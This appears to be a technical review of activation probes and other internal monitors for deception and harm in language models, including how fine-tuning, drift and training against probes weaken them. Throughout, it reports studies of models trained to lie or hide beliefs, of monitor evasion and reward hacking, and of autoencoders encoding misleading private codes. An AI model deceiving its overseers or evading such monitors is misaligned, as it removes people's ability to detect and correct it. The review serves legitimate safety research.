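In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the Apollo probe, a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It is trained on short factual statements, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. Because the statements are the same in both cases, the classifier has to rely on whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

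Developers also choose which layer the monitor reads, usually by trying several and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of deception probes was close to chance in early layers, highest in the middle layers and slightly lower in the later ones.

The next choice is which tokens to read. The Apollo probe averages its score over every token of the reply, which works badly for long texts because twenty harmful tokens in a conversation of 20,000 make up only 0.1% of the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens or short windows. Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie?" after its reply and read the activation vector at the "yes" or "no" that follows.

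Finally, developers run the probe on ordinary text and set the threshold so that only a small share of it, often 1%, triggers an alarm. Mistakes in this step can change the reported detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

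Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when lies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, a million replies contain 100 lies. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lie. They instructed 31 open models to lie about trivia, and they trained 13 models to hide something. Some of the trained models, for example, treated the user as female when translating into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

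The table compares results for the trained models with results for instructed lies by the models they were trained from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed / trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed / trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
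| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

On trained-in lies, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest reply about three times out of four, but its threshold hardly separated them, so part of its failure is a detection error that a better threshold could reduce. The Apollo probe also did badly when ordinary models were told to keep the same secret about gender, so training the lie into the model was not the only cause. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on those instructed models, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

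A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of software agents under pressure, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

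That probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts from another model, Gemini. It can detect a falsehood that is apparent from the transcript, such as the coding assistant's "Yes" after a failed test, but it has no access to Gemini's internal representations. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which a language model reading transcripts was the best detector overall but could not detect lies that depended on the speaking model's knowledge. The speaking model's own activations are a more promising source of evidence for such lies.

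Those activations may contain many copies of the relevant information. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly fitted a linear probe and deleted its direction. They found 20 directions that encoded deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. A monitor that reads only one of these directions leaves the rest in the unsupervised channel, though the model may not use them.

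### Harm probes and their use in deployment

Probes for harmful intent have produced stronger results, partly because developers can label harm from the conversation without knowing what the model believes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens, so each score can reflect the whole conversation so far.

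A language model divided the training conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled about a million chunks as harmful or harmless. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations triggered any alarm. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and raised an alarm in 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks at the same setting. The probe learned from the labels, and the model that made them used many more steps per chunk than Kimi K3 did.

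With the threshold unchanged, the results on other kinds of input varied:

- In 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe raised an alarm in 0.56%.
- On isolated requests about cyberattacks, it detected 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of harmless ones. Language models reading the text did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.
- On recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards, it reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still succeeded unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

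The attackers received no feedback from the probe, so the last result does not show how well it would perform against attackers who adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Activation monitors are already in commercial use. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They studied probes on users' requests and left probes on the model's replies to future work. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that leading laboratories use activation probes as safeguards.

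These probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Developers often combine them with a slower check. In the Gemini experiments, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the estimates are imprecise.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes with a threshold set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chats. The best probe resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The errors of this probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than the errors of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to use a probe and a classifier together.

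This evidence is about misuse by users. It offers little support for relying on a probe to detect deception by the model itself, where the correct label depends on something the conversation may not show.

### What a deception probe may be measuring

A probe trained on instructed lies can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. Natarajan and colleagues compared about 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompts in the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. They also found that different kinds of deception needed different probes. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind in hindsight raised it by 0.108.

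von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They asked models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each false answer came after a character prompt and each true one after the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character prompt.

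Another test separated truth from instruction-following. The model received a sum and an instruction to answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer used them. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked the answers in reverse.

| Training examples for the probe | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
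| Facts after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. It is also trained on extra examples in which the model is told to give the wrong answer, so the true answer goes against the instruction and is unlikely. Truth and obedience usually go together, but in these examples they don't, so the probe learns to rely on truth.

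The test against obedience is deliberately extreme. A low score there means that obedience influenced the probe's output more than truth did, but the probe may still contain information about truth. The new probe's perfect result is unsurprising because its training was designed for that kind of conflict, so its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's confounder tests, yet its AUROC on same-prompt role-play was only 0.171.

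There is also disagreement about what should count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant says, because a false answer can harm users whatever its cause. But if a lie must be a knowing falsehood, a model that fully adopts a character's beliefs may not be lying. A probe that does not flag a lie during role-play might then be correct, though the study counts this as an error.

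### Telling poor labels from moved information

A probe may therefore miss a lie because it never measured deception, or because it measured deception well until the information moved to activations it does not read. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game in which the first kind of failure can look exactly like the second.

In the game, the prompt states a secret bit. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true bit from the answer that the game requires, because they are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any fixed probe:

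AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. The probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth because it was ranking the answers in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

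The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, and the bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. The result still shows that a very low score does not prove the information is missing. The remedy is harder to apply, because developers may have no labelled lies from a model they have not yet caught lying.

To find out whether information has moved, researchers need two versions of the model and test examples in which truth does not match obedience, role or topic. They would keep the original probe fixed and train a new one with better labels.

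| Original probe, earlier model | Original probe, later model | Fresh probe, later model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The labels were poor from the start |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The information moved or changed form |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or the fresh probe cannot read it |

Retraining the probe for each version with the original labels can create false differences between versions. Jayabahu gave one model, with unchanged weights, 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on allies for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080.

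Activations can shift during training for reasons other than the monitor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still intact. A linear adjustment between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

A monitor can also miss a concept even if the model has not been retrained. Kowalski and colleagues found that monitors detected a concept far better when models engaged with it than when the models suppressed it.

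Showing that information has moved does not establish a bypass, because the output may not depend on the information in its new place. Jayabahu changed the lying Gemma model's activations along the direction that best revealed the truth, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. This is a weak test of whether the model uses the information, because the change was the same for every question. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) report the reverse case, in which directions learned by fine-tuning steered models effectively but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

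### Describing activations in words

A probe can detect only the concept its developers chose. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation vector in text, so its output might include something nobody thought to label. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the vector h into text, and a second, the reconstructor, uses only that text to produce a new vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ point in the same direction as h.

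A description can pass this test while its details are false. Dingeto examined a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he changed one specific claim at a time, the reconstruction became worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This check is not very sensitive, so the true share may be higher, but the general subject of the text seems to account for most of the score.

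The July 2026 study also found private codes in artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description was known exactly. The verbalizer used false statements to carry information that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. For example, it could write "the buyer is a sailor" whenever the price was high, which would mislead a reader about the buyer without revealing the price.

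Such codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training, which did not reward secrecy. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the coded statements lost most of their effect on the reconstruction, while true statements kept theirs. The codes were therefore conventions specific to the original pair of models.

Dingeto's proposed repair, called RECAP, trains the monitored model itself. Small linear classifiers read its activations during training and predict chosen facts about the text, and the model learns to keep those facts readable:

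total loss = language-model loss + w × classifier loss

Here w is the weight on readability. In the artificial scenes, new autoencoders trained on the resulting models described the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no codes. Training for readability raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.001 nats, or about 0.0014 bits.

The repair was less complete on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Newly trained probes detected 64 chosen words with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. But only 44% of the words in the verbalizer's descriptions were correct, up from 6%, and false wording still affected the reconstruction. The probes were therefore more reliable than the descriptions and could be used to check them.

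RECAP protects only the facts that developers choose. For words outside that selection, monitoring was no better than it was without RECAP. The chosen facts also became harder to read from the activations within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning without the extra classifiers. Changing the activations that held these facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model could store a readable copy for the monitor and rely on something else to produce its output.

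### Whether a reader can reject a false description

Denamganaï proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. If the verbalizer swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before producing its vector, the score does not change, but anyone who reads the words normally gets the opposite message.

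He then tested published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B on 96 real conversations and for Gemma 3 12B on 93. For each conversation, a monitor had to choose between a true account and similar accounts with one or two false details. He scored each monitor on a scale where 0% was its performance with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking.

A language model monitor gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma from reading the descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% from reading the transcripts. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They conveyed the subject of a conversation well but gave little help in rejecting a plausible falsehood about that subject.

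Private codes did not explain this failure. A reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer did no worse than the one that had, although Gemma's pair did show some private conventions. The Qwen result agrees with Dingeto's finding that the published Qwen autoencoder mainly lost specific details, while private codes were the problem in the artificial scenes. All the monitors were automated, so the figures are only indirect evidence about human readers.

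A second experiment tests hidden influences on an answer more directly. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and ran the models with and without them to see when a hint caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint. A description that doesn't mention an influence is therefore poor evidence that there was none, even when a simple probe could detect it.

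### Describing activations with a concept list

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of concepts instead of free text. An encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A second language model, the decoder, receives only those concepts and a question about the first model. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many different questions.

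The researchers trained both parts to predict the next stretch of ordinary web text, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about its user. With enough training, the decoder was about as accurate as one that received the full activations. Huang and colleagues also report that the decoder revealed that the model had used hints, which the model did not disclose when asked. But on some harder tasks, restricting the decoder to a concept list reduced its accuracy.

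People can check which concepts led to a decoder's answer, but a separate automated process writes the concept descriptions, which may omit what matters. In one example, the decoder was asked whether the model assumed its user was male. Two of the concepts that helped it answer were described as the word "Jeff" and the name "Luis". These concepts carried information about gender that their descriptions didn't mention, which resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck.

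The concept list also limits only the decoder. Llama's later layers still receive the full activation vector, so tracing the decoder's answer to a concept explains the decoder's prediction but does not show that Llama used the concept.

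## What happens when training pushes on the monitored concept

Developers often keep training a model after attaching a monitor to it, and any training that changes the activations can change what the monitor reads. This training takes three forms. Ordinary task training rewards only better answers and doesn't use the monitor. Joint training fits the concept scores and the task together. Training with a penalty on the monitor's score rewards the model for keeping that score low.

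### Ordinary training and joint training

A probe's weights w stay fixed after fitting, but task training keeps changing the activation vector h, and nothing in the task loss ties w · h to the concept. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how far probes drift when no training signal targets them. Duan fitted linear probes to two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan then froze the probes and put the models through up to twelve routine updates, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

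| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers less precisely) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

AUC understates how much detection worsens at strict thresholds. Across all the updates, the high-stakes probe's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. The personal-data probe was the most fragile, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data from text. But fine-tuning for safe refusals left the refusal probe comparatively stable, so training a behaviour does not always disturb the probe that monitors it.

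In most cases the information was still in the model. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance across 42 test cases.

Ordinary training can also make a concept harder for new probes to read. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the preferred one. When a text classifier picked the less toxic reply in each pair, existing toxicity probes had an AUC of 0.87 after training and newly trained ones had 0.77. When a probe picked the reply instead, existing probes that were not used in training had an AUC of 0.94 and new ones had 0.93. These results are noisy and come from single runs on a model with 1 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold. Still, they suggest that keeping a probe out of training is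 not enough to keep it accurate.

Drift can make a monitor miss lies even if nothing in training works against it. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation. Every score then changes by w · c, so the ranking of lies and honest replies stays the same, and so does the AUC. But if w · c is negative, lies that used to trigger the alarm may now score below the threshold. The developer sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the model has become more honest.

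Joint training limits drift because the labels keep correcting the concept scores, but only on labelled examples. Training also adjusts the scores to reduce errors in the answer, which let information leak into them in the image experiments. In Steerling-8B, the labelled and discovered parts came to overlap late in training despite a loss that discouraged overlap.

### What a penalty on the score can remove

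A penalty makes the monitor part of the objective. Let the monitor's score be s = w · h + b, and let training minimize:

task loss + λ · ρ(s)

Here ρ is a function that rises with the score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation vector is:

λ · ρ′(s) · w

The component of this gradient along any direction v perpendicular to w is λ · ρ′(s) · (w · v), which is zero, so only the task loss acts on the activations along v. The penalty cannot by itself remove information about deception stored along v, and the task loss may preserve that information if that information improves the answers. The same holds with several linear probes for every direction perpendicular to all of their weight vectors.

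How strongly the task loss pushes a concept into unmonitored directions depends on whether the concept helps with the task. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) analyses the extreme case of a small linear model in which a fixed edit completely removes the monitored directions. The task loss then writes the concept into the remaining directions at a rate proportional to the average of δ · c, where δ is the error in the answer and c is the concept's value. If the concept would not help reduce the error, this average is zero and training does not bring the concept back.

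The chain-rule argument shows only that the penalty does not reward moving h along v. The same weights produce the activations in every direction, so a training step that lowers w · h will usually move h along v as well, which may weaken or strengthen the information there. If the monitor is nonlinear, its gradient points in different directions for different inputs, so a penalty on its score can act on more of the representation.

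Honest behaviour may also be the easier solution. If the assistant stops lying about test results, the score falls because the model has no lie left to represent in any direction. This may require only a small change in a model that starts out honest and gains little from lying.

The score can also enter training in two different ways. When a model generates its own replies, Fel and colleagues split the gradient of the average penalty into two terms:

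average of [ρ(s) · ∇ log π(reply)] + average of [ρ′(s) · ∇s]

π(reply) is the probability that the model writes the reply, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term changes which replies the model writes. The second changes the score that a given reply receives, and it is the one to which the chain-rule argument applies. Developers can drop the second term by treating the score as a fixed number, as they would an ordinary reward.

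### When lie-detector training produced honest models

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector only to label training data. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts information given earlier in the conversation. For the detector, they trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled the rest by simulating people who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

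If the detector catches a share T of lies and the model cannot tell which, a lie earns on average:

2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T

An honest response earns a reward of 1, which is more than the average lie earns whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. When it catches 95% of them (T = 95%), the average lie earns −0.85. A model then gains from lying only if it can identify which lies the detector is likely to miss.

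Cundy and Gleave identified three conditions that favoured honest models:

- **An accurate detector.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. This model learned by reinforcement, writing its own replies and receiving rewards for them.
- **Regularization toward the original model.** Training subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, raising β brought the share of deceptive replies close to zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less.
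- **Off-policy training.** DPO learned from a fixed set of replies and never tried out its own. Deceptive replies stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies, and one model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies gave 15% deceptive replies.

Other runs ended with models that evaded the detector. A study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), cited in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), also found both outcomes.

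The benefit of regularization probably depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1's developers had already trained it to be honest, so staying close to it favoured honesty. Staying close to a deceptive model would presumably preserve deception.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies of the relevant kind. Their own detector did so on lies that contradicted the prompt, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on lies learned in training were far less accurate, so many current probes don't meet the recommendation in the cases that matter most.

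High accuracy before training also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work during training. Wong and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a coding task whose reward had a loophole. Simulated monitors with random errors were at least as good at preventing misuse of the loophole as real monitors that had equal or higher accuracy before training. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors usually have a pattern that the model can learn during training.

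In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) made models more honest even with the gradient passing through the probe. At each step, the model wrote replies, and training pushed the probe's score for each token below −1. A second loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. After every step, the researchers updated the probes on the model's new activations for the same labelled examples.

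The method was tested on Qwen3-14B with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs.

| Probe used in training | MASK honesty score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Several nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

The gains came with no drop in performance on general benchmarks, and the replies stayed coherent. New linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the trained models, compared with 0.99 on the original model. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, probes that stayed frozen during training did not produce comparable improvements.

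The honesty scores are probably somewhat too high, because Libon and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same benchmark that produced these scores. The new probes' scores show that information about dishonesty was still present, but they don't show that any remaining lies depend on it.

In the experiment on harmful requests, the trained models sometimes scored well without behaving well. They rarely refused openly. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe, and many replies were broken text. The penalty specifies what a model should avoid but does not define a good answer.

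### Safeguards during training

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. Wehner and Fritz found that probes kept out of their DPO runs had AUCs of 0.94 after training with one other probe and 0.99 with ten. But two probes fitted to the same examples may make the same mistakes, so a held-out monitor should ideally use different data, layers or methods. The monitor also stops being independent if developers adjust the training until it gives a good reading. Fel and colleagues note that changing rewards or settings in response to observed misbehaviour puts indirect pressure on monitors.

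Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the trained model wrote, and the probe uses the copy's activations to compute the reward. Training can then change the text but not how the copy processes it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this design to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. The complete system, which also detected and corrected doubtful claims, produced 58% fewer false claims. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself making fewer. Goodfire's post about the study, also titled *Features as Rewards*, adds that the probe still worked as a monitor after training.

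Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compared this design with others by training two models to avoid harmful replies. The table gives the AUROC of a probe fitted before training and kept fixed.

| How training used the harmfulness score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (original model) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| As a reward, read from a frozen copy | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| As a reward, read from the model itself | 0.84 | 0.85 |
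| As a loss, with the gradient passing through the score | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The frozen copy did no better than the model's own activations, so blocking the gradient seems to have mattered more than using a frozen copy. A further test supports this. When the researchers added a loss that sent a gradient through the probe to training that had previously blocked it, the original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one run. The rewards that preserved the probe also made the models refuse more safe requests, and much longer training with the frozen copy produced repeated refusals and long moralizing passages.

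A frozen copy reads the trained model's text but not its activations, so it may miss a lie that depends on something the trained model learned after the copy was made. The developer therefore still needs a probe on the trained model itself.

Developers can also drop flagged replies from training instead of penalizing them. The model learns nothing from the dropped replies, so it gets less information about the monitor. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues found that dropping replies kept the probe's readings similar to those from the original model, but did not always stop the model from misusing the loophole.

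They then combined dropping with a more sensitive threshold and easier training problems. In a medical chat task, this reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model whose reward had no such loophole. In a biography-writing task, the combination reduced invented facts by only 9 points. Fel and colleagues tried a similar method in a number game where the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Removing the attempts that cheated worked in one training run out of three.

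A different approach is to penalize a model's use of a concept while leaving the information in place. Fel and colleagues calculate how much the output changes when the activation moves a little along the concept's direction, then penalize the square of that change. They tested several versions on a bird classifier whose training photographs always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 52% to between 93% and 98%. With some versions, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, but the most accurate versions lost that information.

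They also applied this kind of penalty while training a language model with DPO on data that normally makes it more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. The model gained the usual benchmark improvements without becoming more sycophantic. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still had a perfect AUROC.

Developers need to recheck the monitor after each update, whatever the training method. Duan recommends rechecking by default after any fine-tuning, with lighter checks after quantization. If a probe has drifted, developers can sometimes repair it without new labels by fitting an adjustment between the old and new activations, as Dingeto did. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the personal-data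 probes returned to about their original level.

If realignment fails, developers can train a new probe. Fel and colleagues suggest relaxing one restriction at a time:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe there.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Use a different model to judge the input or output.

The step at which detection recovers indicates what has changed. If it recovers only at the last step, that does not show that the concept is still readable inside the trained model. Retraining the probe also requires reliable labels, which are hard to get for deception. If developers then use the new probe in training, they need another probe to check the result.

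### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some critics object to any training that uses interpretability tools. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 version of the objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." On this view, penalizing bad thoughts rewards both better thoughts and less detectable ones. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique".

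In a comment on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), one critic raises the related objection that developers need interpretability tools as a held-out test set for alignment. A tool used to train the model cannot provide an independent check on it, even if its readings stay accurate.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, replies that this is a normal area of safety research. Nanda does not know whether using such methods on the most capable models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda also expects little immediate risk or benefit, because the methods would be very awkward to fit into current training systems.

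Other defenders accept Yudkowsky's point but deny that it settles the matter. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that some methods may greatly reduce misalignment while making models only slightly harder to interpret. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that the danger lies in training on every reliable monitoring method at once, which would leave none to check the result. Goodfire, which produced much of the favourable evidence, has a commercial interest in the question because its training platform, Silico, can use probes as rewards.

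In most of the settings that Fel and colleagues tested, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, a new linear probe could still read the monitored concept after the model had been trained on a probe. Such training therefore does not always destroy the ability to monitor the concept. They leave open whether a new probe would still work for the largest models and training runs.

The objection about independent checks still applies to these results. The researchers could tell honest models from evasive ones because they had another source of evidence, such as facts in the prompt, a forbidden file or a separate judge. A developer who trains on a deception probe because nothing else detects the deception has no such evidence. A low probe score after training could mean the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.
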